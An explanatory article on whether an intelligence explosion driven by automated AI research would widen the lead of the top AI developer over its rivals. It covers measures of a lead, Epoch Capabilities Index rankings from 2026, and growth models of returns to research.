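# Would an intelligence explosion widen the gaps between AI developers?

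## What does it mean for the gap between AI developers to widen?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, making progress much faster than before. During such a period, the leading developer might pull further ahead of the others, or the others might stay close behind throughout. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, partly because some of the relevant facts aren't known yet and partly because people use the word "gap" to mean different things.

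### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good left implicit, that this step has to repeat, with each system building another that is better at AI research than itself.

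Good's argument started from a machine already beyond any human. Current versions start at a lower level of capability, with automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. That work includes forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, collecting data, and deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as some degree of automation. By that standard, automation is well under way. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes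 with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Full automation is a further step. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will arrive by the end of 2028.

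In the feedback loop, better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The loop could still weaken because good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up chips and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Among the workshop participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expected a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

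### Software, chips and factories

AI could improve more than algorithms. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops by what improves and how long each round takes.

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training. The chief delay is the three months or so it takes to train a new top model, and post-training adjustments take much less.
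- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories must then adopt the new technology and print a stock of new chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine the raw materials as well. A new chip factory takes years.

Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and build on one another, which gives three kinds of explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone sustains the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software plus chip technology and 90% for the full stack, leaving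 aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. It measures the room for growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Software might add about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits, software and chip technology together about 18, and the full stack about 23 using energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

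For rival developers, the main difference between the kinds of intelligence explosion is who has to cooperate. A company with a large stock of chips and the best algorithms could run a software explosion more or less by itself, and Forethought thinks power could then concentrate in one country or even one company. An AI-technology explosion would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour places that can build industry quickly, and Forethought names China and the Gulf states. A head start of a few months therefore looks most dangerous in a software explosion, because each round of improvement is short and the leader needs the fewest outsiders.

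### Three measures of a lead

Here, the leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is any developer behind it. There are at least three ways to measure the gap between them.

The **time lead** is how long the follower takes, in calendar time, to reach the capability the leader has now. If the follower reaches in June the capability the leader had in March, the time lead in March was three months. The **capability gap** is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same date, as a ratio or a difference on some stated scale. The lead in **months of progress at today's pace** expresses that gap as the number of months the field would need, at its current pace, to get from the follower's level to the leader's.

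A developer's lead can be measured in calendar time or in months of progress at today's pace. The two measures match as long as that pace holds. Now suppose research speeds up tenfold for everyone. Chan and colleagues calculate that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A follower still three months behind in calendar time would be behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace, up from 3.

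Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares the gap between AI developers to the gap between two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, they stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows. He wrote the review to correct his 2019 argument, which treated a lead measured in ideas and one measured in clock time as the same thing.

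The table gives some worked cases. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The figures in the last column follow from that estimate, assuming both developers move at the same speed.

| Pace of research | Time lead | Lead in months of today's progress | Leader's effective compute relative to follower's |
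|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Ten times today's | 3 months | 30 | about 320 times |
| Ten times today's | 1 month | 10 | about 7 times |
| Ten times today's | 9 days | 3 | 1.8 times |

In the one-month row, the follower has cut the time lead by two thirds, but the capability gap is more than three times as large as it was at the start. The follower is therefore catching up in time while falling behind in capability. To keep the capability gap at its original size, it would have to cut the time lead to nine days.

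All this assumes that the follower speeds up too. The follower in the second row is 30 months of today's progress behind. If it stayed at today's pace, it would need 30 calendar months to reach the leader's present level, so the time lead would be 30 months. The time lead therefore depends heavily on whether an acceleration stays inside one company.

How large a gap looks, and whether it is widening, also depends on the scale. Forethought equates 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute with about four jumps of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. By that conversion, a factor of 320 is a little less than one jump. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the leader stays three months ahead, the ratio between developers stays at 1.8, but the absolute difference grows tenfold every year, even without an intelligence explosion. There is also no neutral scale for comparing developers.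 Ord observes that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, and that recent models often track the computational efficiency of AI instead.

Whether capability or calendar time is the better measure of a lead depends on what the lead is for. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological history of the last century running at ten times its actual speed, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country 200 days behind would then be discovering fission while its rival tested a bomb. In a direct contest like that, the relevant measure is the capability gap. But people and institutions would not speed up tenfold. A parliament would still need months to pass a law, so calendar time would still matter to anyone trying to organise a response.

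The gap is also hard for outsiders to measure, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the difference between the best systems inside companies and the best public ones. A comparison of released models could then miss much of the leader's advantage.

### Four claims that travel together

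People who predict that an intelligence explosion will widen the gap may mean that the capability gap grows, that the time lead grows, that today's leader stays in front, or that the leader gains decisive power over everyone else. The last outcome is known in the literature as a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so.

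Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) collected many such statements in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and called the outlook behind them the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, once AI does most AI research, any gap in capability can only grow at an increasing rate, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The doctrine also holds that the leader then turns its AI into weapons and defences that let it neutralise its rivals easily.

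Predictions about the gap between AI developers are about different things. One, in an Anthropic pitch deck, was about who stays in front: the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, was about power. He thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, since a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This doesn't require the time lead to grow. Ord is more guarded. He expects the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind to widen, and says this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

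Each of these claims can be true while another is false. In Kokotajlo's car example, the capability gap grows while the time lead stays fixed. A follower with more chips might overtake the leader halfway through the acceleration and then pull far ahead, which would widen the gap but leave the original leader behind. A leader might also stay only a week ahead for decades. And a very large technical lead might bring less power than the leader hoped. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval still take their usual time.

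### Who is competing

"Developer" usually means a company, but much of the worry is about countries, or blocs such as the United States and its allies. Gaps between companies and gaps between countries can change in different directions. Suppose a second American company and a Chinese company are each six months behind the leading American company. A year later, the second American company is within one month of the leader, perhaps because it hired some of the leader's staff, while the Chinese company is twelve months behind. The gap between the American companies has narrowed, but the gap between the countries has doubled. Two countries could also draw level because each has one company at the frontier, even as every other company in both drops out.

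The level also affects how alarming a given lead is. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with him about the 2019 argument, accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company that takes over a government without a war, through lobbying and activism boosted by its technology.

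### Two intuitions

Many people's first thought is that the leader's advantage will compound. When AI does the research, the leader does it with better models than its followers have, so it finds the next improvement sooner and then uses it to find the one after. It can also keep its best model to itself. Money may add to the effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological feedback loop and an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. The paper models an economy rather than a race between firms, but a company selling the best AI could similarly afford more chips than its rivals and widen its lead.

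The gap could instead narrow, because knowledge spreads. Ideas leak, employees change jobs, and followers learn from the leader's example which goals are reachable. Kokotajlo argues that if most of what drives a leader's progress is available to everyone, its lead in calendar time shrinks as general progress speeds up. Growth may also run into limits. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems usually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, and followers have time to catch up once the leader reaches the flat part. They also expect the work today's AI can do to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. But they make an exception for adversarial situations, where a cheap year-old system may be useless against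 an opponent with a current one.

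## How large are the gaps now, and has automation changed them?

As of late 2026, the leading American developers are within weeks or a few months of one another on public tests. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are roughly four to seven months behind the leader. If an intelligence explosion began now, the gaps would start at about that size, although these figures cover only models that developers have released or let outsiders test.

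### How often the lead changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful measure for comparing AI models over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from more than 50 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. The index needs many benchmarks because a single one can't cover several years of progress. Early models fail nearly all of a hard test, and later models pass nearly all of an easy one.

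Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

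On this index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

But the seven-week figure measures how long a model stays in the lead, and a company often replaces its own leading model. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led almost continuously from April 2025 to June 2026, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and their successors. The main interruption was about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. The lead therefore passed between companies much less often than the figure of 17 suggests.

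But the margins were often small. The table shows six companies' positions on 16 June 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores. The last column shows how long before that date a rival first reached the same score.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months since a rival reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
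| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |

Anthropic was nearly two months behind by date but only 0.3 points behind by score, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The order at the top is also uncertain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, and the scores in the table put GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead.

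The order changed again in the autumn. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

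After those releases, the three companies' models scored close together on a second public ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, based on figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

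### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have been seven months behind American models on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

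Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month lag should correspond to about 5 points. The measured gap is 8 points. Part of the difference is that the top score rose unusually fast in early 2026, from 154.7 in December to 161.3 in April. That is 18 points a year, and at that pace a four-month lag equals 6 points.

The rest probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. When a new model passes the level that a follower will later reach, it usually overshoots by a point or two, which adds to the point gap but not to the lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks,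 GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind, roughly double the lag.

Two governments have measured the gap in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests, so on its figures the gap has narrowed. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

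These findings are compatible. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. Its figure of four to seven months is how long ago the leaders were at GLM-5.2's level. It doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to reach the leaders' June level, which nobody could measure until Z.ai got there. All the published lags have this weakness. If the leader improves suddenly, the gap in points grows at once, but the lag in months may not grow until much later.

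By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, PYMNTS reported. The tests were different, so these results don't measure the gap, but they give some idea of what a half-year lag can mean in practice.

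### Has automation widened anything yet?

If partial automation widens gaps, some sign of it might be visible by now, since a reported 26% of Anthropic's research was automated by August.

OpenAI's safety framework uses a threshold instead of a percentage. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the company's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, didn't reach it. OpenAI's threshold can't be converted into Anthropic's percentage, so the two measures can't establish which company has automated more, and neither covers Google. Each company also chose its own measure and applied it to its own models.

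Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the resulting speedup has to be estimated separately. Suppose research needs a fixed mix of tasks, and AI does 26% of the work instantly and for free. People then have 74% of the work left, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The real speedup would be smaller if experiments have to wait for chips, and it could be larger if cheap AI labour lets researchers try many things they would never have had time for.

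At 1.35 times its recent pace, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 19 points a year instead of 14. Over six months, the difference would be 2.5 points, half the jump from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2. Automation on the scale Anthropic reports could therefore be speeding up research even if the effect is very hard to see in the data.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the best candidate for a visible effect of automation. It beat the previous record by 5 points about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, while the earlier trend would have predicted a gain of 2 to 3. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but caution that this score is only one data point. The frontier has always moved in jumps, so a single record is weak evidence about pace.

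Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't show that automation was the cause, because new training methods can produce a large acceleration without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the top score sped up by 90% in April 2024, long before Anthropic reported any substantial automation. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

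The gaps have moved in different directions. The average open-weight lag grew by a month between the two estimates, but the later estimate came out in May 2026, before most of the summer's reported automation. AISI measured a narrower cyber gap than before. Google was 6 points behind in June but within a few points of the leaders by October, while Anthropic's share of automated research was rising. Anthropic took a clear lead in November, but it is too early to know whether that lead will last longer than earlier ones. The public data don't show a sustained widening effect, though they don't rule out a small one.

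### Why public rankings may mislead

Rankings date each model from its release, so they leave out any internal deployment before it. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model to reach the self-improvement threshold, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 has training data up to June 2026 and was released in November. Training and testing took up some of those five months, but outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had a usable version before the release.

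Such delays distort comparisons only when they differ between companies. If a leader uses a model internally for five months before release and a follower does so for one, public dates understate the leader's advantage by four months. At the recent pace, that is about 5 index points, as large as the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 took the record. If the follower holds its models back longer than the leader does, public dates overstate the leader's advantage.

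Restricted releases raise a similar problem, because a cyber test of a company's ordinary public model could understate what the company can do with its own systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

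**Saturated benchmarks** make it hard to see how far apart the top models are. On the curve given earlier, going from 169 to 174 points raises the expected score on ARC-AGI only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The same improvement raises the expected score on WeirdML by about 4 percentage points, because its slope is gentler. As more benchmarks saturate like ARC-AGI, the top models' overall scores depend on fewer results.

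A perfect score is especially awkward because it would imply infinite capability on a logistic curve, so the analyst has to replace 100% with a slightly lower figure. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of figure matters for the version of the index that Epoch AI introduced in November.

That version does make some of the uncertainty easier to read. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For weaker models, the uncertainty can be larger than the gap to the leader. In Epoch AI's earlier scores, GLM-5.2 was less than 9 points behind the leader, but its range spanned 11 points, from 149 to 160.

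Some of the underlying results come from the developers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report their most flattering scores. To counter this, it runs its own tests and collects independent results. But a developer can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which could make a follower look closer to the leader on public tests than it is.

**The index may not track research ability**, the capability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For a long time, a 5-point lead might make almost no difference to research. It could then make a great difference if it lets a model run a project without constant correction.

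A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Much AI research consists of writing and debugging code, so the company in second place overall may have had the more useful research tool.

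Newer tests are meant to resemble real work more closely, and they don't produce the same ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, including AI self-improvement and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee.

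### What widening would look like

The clearest sign of a widening gap would be a company that stays in front through several rounds of releases while its lead over the second company grows. Successive leads of 2, 4 and 8 points would be hard to dismiss. Each figure should be an average over a whole release cycle, because the lead looks largest when the leader launches a model and smallest when the follower releases its own.

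A growing time lead would show up more slowly. If rivals needed two months to match one of the leader's models, four months to match the next and seven to match the one after, its lead would be growing. But a lag can be measured only once a rival catches up, so the seven-month figure would not be known until seven months after that model's release. Until then, the best warning would be the number of months that had passed without a match.

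The capability gap could also widen while every lag stayed the same, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If automation doubled everyone's pace to 28 points a year, an open-weight developer still four months behind would be 9 points behind instead of 5. To tell whether automation had favoured the leader, one would have to check whether the companies that had automated the most research were also speeding up the most, and whether their rivals' scores still followed the old trend.

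Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November of how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish theirs. If several companies did so for their newest internal models, using the same text and dating each result, outsiders could see a gap opening in at least this ability before any of the models came out.

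## Why would accelerating research turn a small lead into a large one?

When research speeds up by the same factor for everyone, a fixed time lead becomes a larger capability gap. The effect could be stronger in an intelligence explosion, because the speed of a developer's research would then depend on how capable its AI already is. The leader's research would therefore move faster than the follower's on any given date. In the simplest model, the returns parameter, r, determines whether this makes the ratio between their capabilities grow.

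### Two developers on one curve

Let A be the capability of a developer's best AI. The model gives the rate at which A rises:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r − 1). If r is above 1, this rate rises with capability, so the more capable developer grows faster in percentage terms. If r is 1, both developers grow at the rate k. If r is below 1, the rate falls as capability rises, so the follower grows faster in percentage terms.

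If two developers follow the same curve three months apart and neither affects the other, the follower reaches each of the leader's levels exactly three months later, so the time lead never changes. (This leaves aside whether an acceleration would also change the time lead.) How the ratio between their levels changes over time depends on r.

- **With r = 1**, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If capability grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead is always worth a factor of 1.8.
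- **With r = 0.5**, capability grows as the square of time. If the follower started from zero nine months ago and the leader twelve months ago, the ratio is (12/9)², or 1.8. A year later it is (24/21)², or 1.3, and it keeps drifting towards 1.
- **With r = 1.5**, capability grows faster than any exponential and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A would become infinite. If the follower is T months from that date, the leader is T − 3 months from it, and the ratio is (T/(T − 3))².

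The table follows two developers with r = 1.5. The doubling times use each developer's growth rate at that moment.

| Follower's months to the asymptote | Follower's doubling time | Leader's doubling time | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.3 months | 7.3 months | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 4.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 2.1 months | 1.0 month | 4 times |
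| 4 | 1.4 months | 11 days | 16 times |

The gap barely changes in the first year and mostly widens over the following eight months, so someone watching only the first year might conclude that acceleration wasn't helping the leader. In the last row, the leader's percentage growth rate is four times the follower's, even though the follower is on exactly the same path three months later.

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes A would become infinite. Researchers use the models because they hope these will fit part of the curve better than an exponential does, and they expect something to stop the growth before the asymptote. The bottom row is therefore more speculative than the top one.

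Whether the gap widens also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so chess programs that improve linearly in Elo improve exponentially in strength. Two programs three months apart on that path would have a constant ratio of strength and a constant difference in Elo, but the ratio of their Elo ratings would shrink. If A stands for computational efficiency, the ratio has a fairly concrete meaning, because a leader with 16 times the efficiency can run 16 times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

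### Where r comes from

These models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, describes crowding, which makes doubling the number of researchers less than double their output because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, for instance, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 40%. The exponent β, above 0, describes how much harder good ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

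With a fixed human staff, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress would be slower than exponential and the ratio between two such developers' technology levels would shrink toward 1. Technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has grown too.

Automation changes the equation because better AI adds researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI: L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

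dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the original model with r = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent, so r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, and growth accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Ord notes that this strictly models an explosion in AI labour. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

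Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a toy example in which a company has one AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and every two papers double the efficiency of the company's AI. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

Suppose each doubling of the research workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the workforce in the model approaches infinity as it nears the eight-month mark. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only in the first case does the difficulty grow faster than the workforce.

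If a second company starts three months after the first, the leader's advantage keeps growing in the explosion but never exceeds one doubling in the fizzle. In the explosion, the leader is two doublings ahead after five months, a factor of 4. After seven months, it has completed seven doublings and the follower two, so it is ahead by a factor of 32. In the fizzle, the leader is one doubling ahead for three months at a time, until the follower completes the same doubling, and the periods in which they are level grow longer.

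### How large are the returns?

Forethought estimates the returns from the history of software. It measures them as the number of times software doubles in capability each time cumulative research doubles. Forethought calls this number r, but we call it q to distinguish it from the exponent r. Both have a threshold of 1, but their other values differ. If crowding is ignored, r = 2 − 1/q, so the worked example with r = 1.5 corresponds to q = 2.

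| Evidence or estimate | q | Equivalent r without crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Forethought's best guess for AI software | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.8 |
| The same guess with a fixed stock of chips | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |

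The figures for the five fields come from Epoch AI. Forethought gives computer vision the most weight because it is the closest to frontier AI, but its range for q is still wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it misses any change in their average quality.

Forethought's guess of 1 to 4 is higher than most of the measured values because those measurements cover only some kinds of improvement. Better training algorithms combine with better fine-tuning and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Forethought thinks these combined gains might double q, and that new capabilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again.

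The reduction to between 0.5 and 2 is at least as important. Researchers made all the historical progress while their computing power was growing. More chips let them run more experiments, and each new scale of computing gave them new easy ideas to try. A software intelligence explosion would largely remove both advantages.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also provide information about large models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Forethought accepts that these methods might only partly make up for the lack of additional chips, which is why its lower range extends so far below 1.

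Values of q within that range predict opposite changes in the gap. At q = 0.5, software improves at a constant absolute rate, and the ratio between the leader's software level and that of a rival three months behind shrinks steadily. At q = 2, the gap widens as the table shows for r = 1.5. Crowding would bring r closer to 1 for any given q and so weaken both effects. The estimates describe whole fields in which researchers could read each other's papers, so a developer working alone from its own secret research might have lower returns.

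How much the gap could widen also depends on how long the acceleration lasts. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation with many different values for the uncertain quantities. They concluded that a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years. At three times today's pace, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at today's pace, or about a 6-fold difference in effective compute. At ten times today's pace, the difference is about 320-fold.

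The simulation's estimate of how far software could improve before reaching its limits came largely from interviews, in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. A co-author later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

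### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Forethought's estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback is now. They test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep progress accelerating even if a developer stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

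- **The return to research** is how much algorithms improve, in percentage terms, for each 1% of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. They infer this from the way scores rise with training compute.
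- **The effect of capability on research** is how much one more index point adds to a developer's research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

With the other two values fixed, each index point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare that threshold with a rough estimate from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

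The true figure for that period may be even lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and engineering labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

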